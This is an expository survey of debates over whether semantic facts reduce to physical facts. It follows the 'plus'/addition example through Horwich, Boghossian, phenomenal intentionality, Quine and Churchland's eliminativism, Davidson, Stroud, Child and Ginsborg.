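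In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams uses rationality to explain much of what Lewis explained by naturalness. On his view, the correct interpretation of a person makes her as reasonable as possible given her experience, and biological functions fix what her experiences represent. When Ruth has seen many horses eat grass and expects the next one to do so, her expectation is more reasonable if "horse" applies to horses than if it applies to horses until next year and cows thereafter. This explains why natural properties matter to reference, since they are the properties it makes sense to generalize about.

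The drawback is that the theory now relies on facts about what is reasonable. Those facts are not obviously semantic, so Williams can still explain semantic facts in non-semantic terms. But whether he has explained them in *physical* terms depends on what reasonableness is. A philosopher who thinks reasons are irreducible could accept the whole theory and reject physicalism.

### Horwich's use theory

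Paul Horwich, who traces the meaning of each word to a basic fact about its use, develops this view most fully in *Meaning* (1998). *Horwich on Meaning and Use* describes the basic fact as a disposition to accept certain sentences containing the word in certain circumstances. To mean red by "red", for instance, might be to have a basic tendency to accept "That is red" when something red is in plain view. For Ruth the condition has this form:

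Ruth means F by a word if and only if her whole use of the word stems from a basic tendency to accept such-and-such sentences in such-and-such circumstances.

Horwich identifies each meaning with its own basic tendency. Like the identification of water with H2O, these identifications are not translations, and he justifies them by what they explain.

Causal theorists usually look for a relation between the word "horse" and horses, because "Ruth means *horse* by 'horse'" seems to describe one. Horwich calls the assumption behind this the constitution fallacy, because a fact that relates two things need not consist in a fact of the same form. A rod's being two metres long, for example, relates the rod to the number two, but the rod is that long because of how its atoms are arranged, and the number is not part of that arrangement. Similarly, "plus" may mean addition because of a tendency that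 we can fully describe without mentioning addition. If Horwich is right, we cannot dismiss a candidate for B just because we cannot tell from it which function Ruth means.

Horwich can say this because he is a deflationist about truth and reference. On this view, if "plus" means addition, it applies to the triple of 68, 57 and 125, and no deeper explanation is needed. But as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reflections on Meaning* points out, his account of *meaning* is not deflationary. It is a claim about what meaning is, and he expects it to support causal explanations of what people say. Salis notes that technical results used to come mainly from truth-conditional semantics, but its rivals now have considerable formal success too. So a linguist's success with truth conditions is not enough to show that meanings consist in relations to the world.

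Dispositional theories also have trouble accounting for how meaning explains what people say. *Horwich on Meaning and Use* argues that if meanings are dispositions to accept sentences, they will not explain the use of words. Boghossian gives a related argument against every theory that identifies meaning with a disposition. Ruth means addition, and this explains why she is disposed to say "125", even if she keeps quiet. Nothing can explain itself, so meaning addition cannot be that disposition.

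Horwich has a good answer, because he distinguishes basic from derived dispositions. Ruth's tendency to say "125" may derive from a basic tendency to accept certain simple sums and rules. Her training and her neurons explain that basic tendency. An opponent would have to show that what she means also explains it, which is far from obvious. Horwich has more trouble explaining why having this tendency amounts to meaning addition and not a deviant function. When Boghossian returned to the question in 2015, he concentrated on that difficulty.

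### Numbers beyond human reach

Boghossian now argues that if natural facts alone determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. He regards this conclusion as somewhat weaker than his earlier claim that facts about content resist reduction. But unlike his arguments from error and explanation, it also poses a problem for philosophers who accept supervenience but not reduction.

The argument develops Kripke's objection from finitude, in which the deviant function gives the sum for all the numbers Ruth could ever take in and 5 for the rest. Even if she would keep giving sums with a bigger brain and a longer life, this shows only what a more powerful Ruth would be disposed to do. Boghossian compares her to a Volkswagen Golf, which is not disposed to overtake a Bentley at full speed just because it would if it had a Ferrari's power.

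C. B. Martin and John Heil suggest instead that Ruth is ready to add numbers of any size, and only her inability to grasp the larger ones stops this readiness from showing. Similarly, a fragile glass is still fragile when packing keeps it from breaking. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird answer that the packing is outside the glass, whereas Ruth's limits are part of her cognitive make-up.

Perhaps part of Ruth's brain embodies the rule for addition, as part of a computer does. Boghossian discusses a simpler device, taken from Edward Stabler. A wire carries pulses from one end to the other, so the same number comes out as goes in. After 57 pulses it fails. We would naturally say that it was computing f(x) = x until it broke. But someone might have wanted a device that carries 57 pulses and then stops, and for that purpose the wire worked perfectly. We decide which function it computes by deciding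 what counts as normal operation, and for machines this depends partly on the designer's intentions. Applying the same answer to Ruth's brain would bring in further semantic facts.

He thinks the problem also arises outside arithmetic. There are only finitely many dogs, but "dog" also applies to every possible dog and to nothing else, which is again an infinite fact about the word.

A believer in supervenience can reply, as Horwich does, that explanations end somewhere, perhaps with the fact that dispositions like Ruth's go with meaning addition. Boghossian accepts that explanations end but thinks some claims about what determines what are plainly implausible. If a photographer says "Stand over there!", it is hard to believe that anything about the photographer fixes the boundary of "there" to a fraction of a millimetre. He also argues that if Ruth's dispositions determine that she means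 addition, no human being could mean the deviant function by an undefined word. Anyone whose answers fitted that function for all the numbers within reach would mean addition instead, and it would be absurd to say that someone must get those numbers wrong to mean the deviant function.

Lewis could accept this last result, since on his view addition is the default meaning. The result is peculiar only if nothing favours addition, so much of the argument depends on the objections to naturalness. A naturalist could also accept the indeterminacy, since it leaves "68 plus 57 is 125" determinately true. But "The sum of two positive numbers is always greater than either" is true of addition and false of the deviant function, so if Ruth's word were indeterminate between them, this simple general statement would have no determinate truth value.

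### Conscious experience as a source of content

Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, groups causal and biological theories together as "tracking" theories and agrees with William Lycan that the existing proposals have been a "dismal failure". He is more sympathetic to philosophers who start from consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* contrasts their approach, whose main ingredient is what it is like to have an experience, with theories based on causes, information or functional roles.

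Terence Horgan and John Tienson note that "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be heard as a remark about relatives who visit or about going to visit them. They think the two experiences differ even if the sounds are the same. Some philosophers conclude that thinking has its own non-sensory feel, and that this feel necessitates what the thought is about. Ruth would then mean addition partly because thinking about addition feels different from thinking about a deviant function. Horgan, Tienson and George Graham argue that content is determinate but physical facts don't determine it, so only this kind of experience can.

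Pautz objects that they have not ruled out all the physicalist answers to Kripke and Quine, and that they say little about how the feel of a thought could select its content. He adds that they overlook ordinary sensory experience. To show that we need non-sensory experience, they would have to show that a community like ours in every physical and sensory respect, but without the extra feel of thinking, would have much less determinate thoughts. Pautz sees no reason to believe this.

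Another worry is that Ruth still believes, when she is asleep, that horses eat grass. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* rejects the approach as a general account because much intentionality is unconscious. Defenders of the approach usually apply it only to conscious thoughts and explain standing beliefs in some other way.

They also appeal to a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat, connected to a computer. It seems to have a rich and largely mistaken view of its surroundings, though it has never tracked anything outside the vat. If the brain's actual environment fixes the truth conditions of its thoughts, its thought "I am not a brain in a vat" may even be true, because its word "vat" refers to something in the computer. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, Papineau shares the intuition that the brain is still wrong about something, but doubts that a basic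 kind of representation built into experience explains why.

In Pautz's own view, sensory experience is the source of all determinate content. He combines this view with Lewis's theory, and develops the combination in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, where Karl sees a round tomato and is also confident that 68 plus 57 will always make 125. Karl's experience of the tomato already represents shape and colour, so the best interpretation of him can start from that content. This is a kind of reduction, since it explains the content of thoughts by the content of experiences together with functional facts. It is a reduction to the physical only if the content of experience is also physical, which Pautz doubts. It is also unclear how experience helps with very large numbers. Ruth's sensory experiences are as finite as her dispositions, so we still need a further reason to interpret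 her as meaning addition.

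## Elimination and irreducible meaning

If no reductive theory of meaning works, we could conclude that there are no semantic facts to reduce, as W. V. Quine and Paul Churchland did in different ways. Or we could conclude that Ruth does mean addition by "plus", although nobody can reduce that fact to non-semantic facts. Donald Davidson, John McDowell and Barry Stroud defended views of this second kind. Philosophers who eliminate meaning have to describe and explain human speech without it. Those who keep it as irreducible have to say how it relates to the physical facts and, if the two covary, why.

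### Quine's replacements for meaning

Quine agreed with Chisholm that we cannot explain intentional words without using others of the same kind. He took this to show "the baselessness of intentional idioms and the emptiness of a science of intention", rather than the need for an independent science of intention. Soames (2012), in *The Place of Quine in Analytic Philosophy*, traces this choice to the indeterminacy of translation. If there were a fact about which things a speaker believes to be rabbits, there would also be a fact about whether to translate her word as "rabbit". Quine accepted the everyday use of "believes" and "means", but he kept such words out of any description of the ultimate structure of reality. In that description we may record that Ruth made the sounds "a hundred and twenty-five", but not that she said that 68 plus 57 is 125.

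Quine also offered substitutes for the notions he gave up, by a procedure he called explication. His model was the ordered pair. Mathematicians often need to treat two objects, taken in a certain order, as a single object. All they require of the pair (x, y) is that

if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w.

Norbert Wiener identified (x, y) with the set {{x}, {y, ∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set, and Kazimierz Kuratowski identified it with {{x}, {x, y}}. These are different sets, but both meet the requirement. On Kuratowski's version, (1, 2) is {{1}, {1, 2}} and (2, 1) is {{2}, {1, 2}}, so the order matters. Quine saw no point in asking which version is right. In his view, neither is what mathematicians had meant all along, but each serves the purpose for which they wanted ordered pairs, so we need no ordered pairs besides these sets. In this sense, he wrote, "explication is elimination".

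Raab (2021), in *Quine on Explication*, divides explication into two steps. We first state the purposes that make the old expression worth keeping, and then find something in a theory we accept that serves them. Some nouns don't warrant explication. For example, nobody can say how many sakes there are, so we rephrase "for her sake" instead of looking for an object that "sake" names. Rudolf Carnap, from whom Quine took the term "explication", also allowed the replacement to differ in meaning from the original as long as we can use it instead.

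Quine replaced the meaning of a sentence with its stimulus meaning, which depends only on when speakers would assent to it or dissent from it. His substitute for reference was a list like Tarski's, restricted to his own present language. To say what Ruth's words refer to, he would translate them into his own words and consult the list. The result depends on which of several equally good translations he uses.

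These substitutes serve far fewer of the purposes of what they replace than Wiener's sets do. If Ruth would assent to "2 plus 2 is 4" and to "68 plus 57 is 125" in every situation, the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning for her. Yet only the second helps explain why she pays 125 for two items priced at 68 and 57. Quine could reply that a scientific explanation would cite her nervous system instead, but then he needs such an explanation, and stimulus meaning doesn't supply it.

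### Churchland and folk psychology

Churchland argued for elimination on different grounds in "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981). When we explain Ruth's payment by what she wants and believes, we rely on generalizations, for example that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. Churchland regards these generalizations as an empirical theory, folk psychology, which may be false like any other. He objects that it explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, learning or how someone catches a ball on the run. He adds that it has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, though people no longer use it to explain the wind and the sea, and that it fits poorly with what neuroscientists and evolutionary biologists have discovered about human beings. He expects a mature neuroscience to replace it, as modern chemistry replaced the theory that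 burning things release a substance called phlogiston.

Churchland's first complaint, that folk psychology leaves much unexplained, is weak, because a theory of the tides can be true without explaining earthquakes. The other complaints are more serious, but folk psychology predicts everyday behavior very well. If Ruth says that she will be at the station at noon on Friday, we can predict where her body will be, and we could not do this from a description of her neurons. False theories have often made good predictions too, as a defender of Churchland may answer. But astronomers who gave up the old theory of the planets had a better one, and we do not yet have a better theory to replace folk psychology.

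Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, says that eliminativists must give a very strong argument against a way of talking that is used in many sciences as well as everyday life. They must also offer another way to describe, explain and predict what people think and say. Devitt believes that no eliminativist has come close to doing either. He adds that opponents of eliminativism should worry about how hard it is proving to give a naturalistic account of truth and reference.

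### "There are no semantic facts" and "semantic facts are physical"

An identity theorist and an eliminativist can agree on all the physical facts about Ruth, but they disagree about whether the sentence "Ruth means addition by 'plus'" is true. The identity theorist thinks Ruth's physical condition makes it true. The eliminativist thinks it is no more true than "the log is giving off phlogiston". In *Physicalism*, Oppy (2001) distinguishes two forms this denial can take. Such sentences may be failed attempts to state truths, or they may not be attempts to state truths at all.

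Kripke's Wittgenstein responds to the sceptic in the second way. *Eliminative Materialism* (Wright 1993) describes this "sceptical solution" as conceding that there are no real facts about content but giving talk about content some other role. Saying that Ruth means addition, for example, might be a way of accepting her as someone whose sums we can trust. This lets us keep the vocabulary of meaning but leaves no facts about meaning for the reductionist to reduce.

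It is sometimes hard to tell elimination from identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, one early interpreter took Richard Rorty to hold that talk about sensations denotes brain states, much as talk about Zeus's thunderbolts denotes electrical discharges. This could mean that Zeus's thunderbolts exist and are electrical, or that there are no such things. Quine thought there was no substantive difference between the two. If explication is elimination, we can say either that a physicalist identifies anger with a bodily state or that she replaces anger with that state. This is plausible when the replacement serves every purpose that mattered, but less plausible for stimulus meaning, which fails to serve many of the purposes of the ordinary notion of meaning.

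An argument that semantic facts supervene on physical facts does not by itself show that there are any semantic facts. If nobody in any possible world means anything, no two worlds can differ in meaning, so supervenience holds trivially, as it does for any property that nothing could have.

Supervenience does not follow as easily from Churchland's view. He argues that folk psychology is false of *us*, which leaves open whether creatures in other worlds have beliefs. A dualist could suggest that in some physical duplicate of our world, special laws attach beliefs to brains exactly like ours. To rule this out, Churchland would need a reason to think beliefs are impossible in such a world, and the falsity of folk psychology in our world does not provide one.

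### Whether denying meaning refutes itself

Many philosophers have thought that nobody can coherently deny that beliefs or meanings exist. Lynne Rudder Baker called the denial "cognitive suicide". The simplest form of the argument is that an eliminativist who sincerely says "There are no beliefs" must believe it, so there is at least one belief.

Devitt objects that this describes the eliminativist in terms she rejects. She agrees that she is in some state that leads her to say what she says, but she denies that it is a belief, and she still has to describe it in some other way. Churchland had made the point with a parody. A vitalist, who thinks that living things contain a vital spirit, could argue that anyone who denies this must lack vital spirit, and so must be dead and cannot be saying anything that deserves an answer. The eliminativist also doesn't have to admit that her own words are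 gibberish, because she rejects a theory about talking, and one can talk without accepting that theory.

Boghossian gave a subtler argument in "The Status of Content" (1990). He asks what the eliminativist will say about sentences that ascribe truth conditions, which have the form "S has the truth condition that p". If she calls them mistaken, as an atheist calls sentences about God mistaken, she seems to face a contradiction. Filled out a little, the reasoning is this:

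1. All statements of the form "S has the truth condition that p" are false.
2. A statement can be false only if it has a truth condition that the world fails to meet.
3. So these statements have truth conditions.
4. But if they are all false, nothing has a truth condition, including these statements.

The eliminativist might say instead that the sentences do not state facts. Boghossian takes this to mean that they have no truth conditions. He argues that the claim makes sense only if truth is a substantial property, which the eliminativist denies.

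Devitt replies that an eliminativist need not accept the first step. If her new theory evaluates sentences by whether the evidence confirms them, she can say without contradiction that the evidence disconfirms every ascription of truth conditions. She may also keep "false" in the deflationist's thin sense, in which to call a statement false is only to deny it. The first step then becomes "All statements that ascribe *substantial* truth conditions are false in the *thin* sense", and the second step fails, because a statement doesn't need a substantial truth condition to be false in the thin sense. If she prefers to say that the ascriptions do not state facts, she can explain this in her own terms. For example, A. J. Ayer, who held that moral judgments express feelings, could distinguish them from factual statements because we cannot verify them.

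This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it depends on a theory that nobody has yet produced. Whatever replaces "true" has to count "68 plus 57 is 125" as a good sentence when Ruth says it and "68 plus 57 is 5" as a bad one, and it has to make the same distinction for sums too long for anyone to work out. If the eliminativist can explain what makes the good sentences good without using semantic terms, she will have solved most of the reductionist's problem, and we could reasonably call her theory an account of meaning. If she can't, she has to persuade us that we can do without the distinction between good and bad sentences.

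Soames argues that Quine's view defeats itself in a different way, based on the substitutes Quine actually offered. Quine says that the physical truths determine the truths of biology but not those of semantics. Because he has given up the ordinary notion of truth, he can speak only of sentences that are true according to the list for his own present language. But the physics of any given time may lack concepts that a complete physics needs. Three hundred years ago, the physical sentences people could formulate did not determine the biological ones, and nothing interesting followed about biology. Quine's claim is important only if it concerns *all* physical truths, including those nobody can yet express.

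A follower of Quine might promise to repeat the claim each time physicists extend their vocabulary. But the promise covers languages that nobody yet speaks, and without a notion of truth that applies to them, it is hard to say what the promise commits him to. This objection compares what Quine's position requires with the concepts he still accepts. It is stronger than the simpler objections because it does not start by attributing beliefs to him.

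### Davidson's anomalous monism

Davidson also denied that any strict laws connect the mental with the physical, but he did not conclude that there are no mental facts. In "Mental Events" he starts from three principles that look inconsistent: mental events cause physical events, as when Ruth's decision to answer makes her lips move; where one event causes another, some strict law covers them; and there are no strict laws about mental events as such. Davidson reconciles the three by arguing that Ruth's decision is a physical event, because it must have a physical description under which a strict physical law applies to it.

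This identity holds between particular events, not kinds of event. When someone else decides on the same answer, that decision may be a quite different kind of physical event. Davidson called the view anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event is physical, and anomalous because no strict laws cover mental events under their mental descriptions.

Davidson denied that there are such laws because of how we work out what people mean. When we interpret Ruth, we look for an account on which she is mostly reasonable and consistent. If she says "5", we ask whether she misheard, is teasing us or means something unusual by "plus", and we prefer the answer that makes the best sense of everything else she does. Physicists don't have to meet this requirement when they describe her brain. If a strict law led from her brain state to her meaning, we could use it to work out what she means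 however badly that interpretation fitted the rest of her life, and Davidson thought we would then no longer be talking about meaning.

Kim objected that Davidson cannot combine this with a serious claim that the mental depends on the physical. Weak supervenience is not enough for such dependence, because it allows a physically identical world to contain different thoughts or none. Strong supervenience requires Ruth to have some physical property that necessitates her meaning addition, and that connection looks just like the kind of psychophysical law Davidson rejects.

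Davidson accepted only the weak version, which he can explain fairly well by the rule that interpreters treat matching speakers alike. He doesn't have to explain the larger covariation across worlds, but only because he doesn't assert it. On his view, therefore, the physical facts about Ruth do not guarantee that she means addition.

Davidson might have resisted the other half of Kim's dilemma. A conditional that begins with a complete physical description of Ruth's universe is hardly a law that anyone could use to bypass interpretation. Perhaps the conditional holds because that description determines which interpretation makes the best sense of her. But that reply would explain the covariation in much the way Lewis's theory of the best interpretation does, and Davidson would have to say why such an explanation is not a reduction.

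### Describing use in semantic terms

Stroud accepts Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use, but he thinks we must describe that use in semantic terms. In his view, "red" means red in a community because people there use it to mean red, or to say that things are red. If we report only which sounds people make and how their bodies then move, we leave out what they are doing. Wittgenstein imagines a builder who calls "Slab!" and an assistant who brings one. Stroud thinks it is a plain fact that the builder has ordered a slab, and that we can state this fact because we know what slabs and orders are.

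Ginsborg (2011), in *Inside and Outside Language*, explains how Stroud answers Kripke's sceptic. Any instruction Ruth had for using "plus", whether a mental image or a rule written in her head, would be one more sign for her to understand. Stroud agrees with the sceptic that no such item fixes what she means. But he denies that she needs one, since she can mean addition without having an instruction to answer "125".

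Stroud gives a reason to stop looking for a reduction and offers instead a description in semantic terms. He may be right that a speaker needs no inner instructions. But if Ruth's community uses "plus" to mean addition, we can still ask why a physically identical community would have to use it that way too, and repeating the semantic description does not help answer that question.

Child agrees that we cannot reduce meaning to use described in non-semantic terms, but he thinks we can say more than Stroud does. In an example he takes from Wittgenstein, one chimpanzee scratches the figure |– –| in the earth and another scratches a row of such figures. If this happens only once, neither has given or followed a rule. Suppose instead that the chimpanzees teach and imitate each other, make failed attempts, and reward and punish the results. If a trained animal then continues patterns it has never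 seen, we would probably say it is following a rule. We learn something about what rule-following involves, although treating an attempt as *failed* is no more basic than following a rule.

In another of Wittgenstein's examples, people have learned to multiply, and we can predict that most of them will say "625" when we ask for 25 times 25. This prediction is about the sounds they will make, and if we couldn't rely on such predictions, we wouldn't say that these people were calculating.

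In "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984), McDowell distinguishes two levels at which we can describe speech. At the level he calls bedrock, we can say, for example, that someone said that the post-box is red, while below bedrock we can say only that she made certain sounds. He accepts that if behaviour described below bedrock became disorderly enough, we could no longer speak of rules, but he denies that any description at that level captures what people mean.

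He is wary of supervenience because it could make what a speaker means now depend on all her later uses of a word. Suppose a friend's use of a word suddenly becomes bizarre next year. We would then have to conclude that we never understood her, but common sense allows that we understood her perfectly well until her use changed.

Child replies that McDowell has chosen the wrong base. What the friend means now supervenes on how she is now disposed to use the word, along with the other non-semantic facts. If her present dispositions match ours, we understand her now even if they change next year, but if they were different all along, we never understood her. Child's claim is that all the semantic facts about a person supervene on all the non-semantic facts taken together. He doesn't try to pair each meaning with a disposition, because what people write when they continue a series also depends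 on whether they want to get it right and where in the series they think they are.

This answers McDowell's objection, and Child can add that a claim about what fixes meaning doesn't imply that we infer meanings from sounds. But his examples make only half of the covariation less mysterious. They help us see why people could not multiply *without* regularities in what they say. Supervenience also requires that the non-semantic facts be *enough* for multiplication, and Child gives no comparable explanation of why they are. He follows Wittgenstein in thinking that once we have described how someone learns a rule, we can go no further.

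### Ginsborg's partial reduction

Ginsborg thinks that Stroud gives up too soon. He rightly insists that we cannot explain "otiose" just by saying that people use it in the same way as "functionless", because someone could know this without understanding either word. To say what "otiose" means, we have to *use* some word with that meaning. But we need not use it to report what anyone means or says. "She is disposed to give the sum when she hears a 'plus' question" contains the word "sum" without stating that she means anything by it. Ginsborg concludes that although nobody can explain a whole language without already having its concepts, it may still be possible to explain meaning without taking meaning for granted. (She understands "giving the sum" as uttering a numeral that denotes it, so a full reduction would have to replace "denotes" as well.)

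Ginsborg also thinks that Kripke's objections from finitude and error lose much of their force if speakers do not have to get instructions from their dispositions. A glass is fragile even if it would decay long before it reached Alpha Centauri, and salt is soluble even though it won't dissolve in a saturated solution. We ascribe these dispositions without listing every condition that could interfere, and Ginsborg sees no reason why a disposition to add should be different.

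But Ginsborg doesn't think that dispositions are sufficient for meaning. Suppose that, because of a psychological quirk, the sound "Slab!" causes the builder's assistant to fetch a slab. He may even know that it has this effect on him, but he still doesn't seem to *understand* the word. Ginsborg suggests that he must also take what he does to be appropriate to what he has heard. This attitude is primitive, in that he can have it without knowing a rule that his action follows or thinking of the shout as having a meaning. On this proposal, Ruth means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer "plus" questions with the sum and, each time she does so, takes her answer to be appropriate in this way.

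Ginsborg calls this account partly reductive, since taking something to be appropriate is arguably already a thought with content. If she is right, the account explains why meaning covaries with dispositions and this one attitude, but a physicalist must still explain why the attitude covaries with the physical. Child doubts that the attitude is primitive, because he thinks that wherever it is unclear whether creatures are following a rule, it is just as unclear whether they are treating their actions as correct. The case of the assistant with the quirk gives Ginsborg some support, because we seem able to imagine that he also has a bare sense of fit without first supposing that he knows what "slab" means.

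Even so, the attitude doesn't help determine what Ruth means. When she forgets to carry the one and answers "115", that answer may seem just as appropriate to her as "125" does when she carries it. Her dispositions therefore have to determine which function she means, which makes the comparison with glass less reassuring. We call a glass fragile because of how it would break on Earth, and seldom need to settle what it would do on Alpha Centauri. But if Ruth means addition, there is a correct answer even for numbers too long for her to take in.
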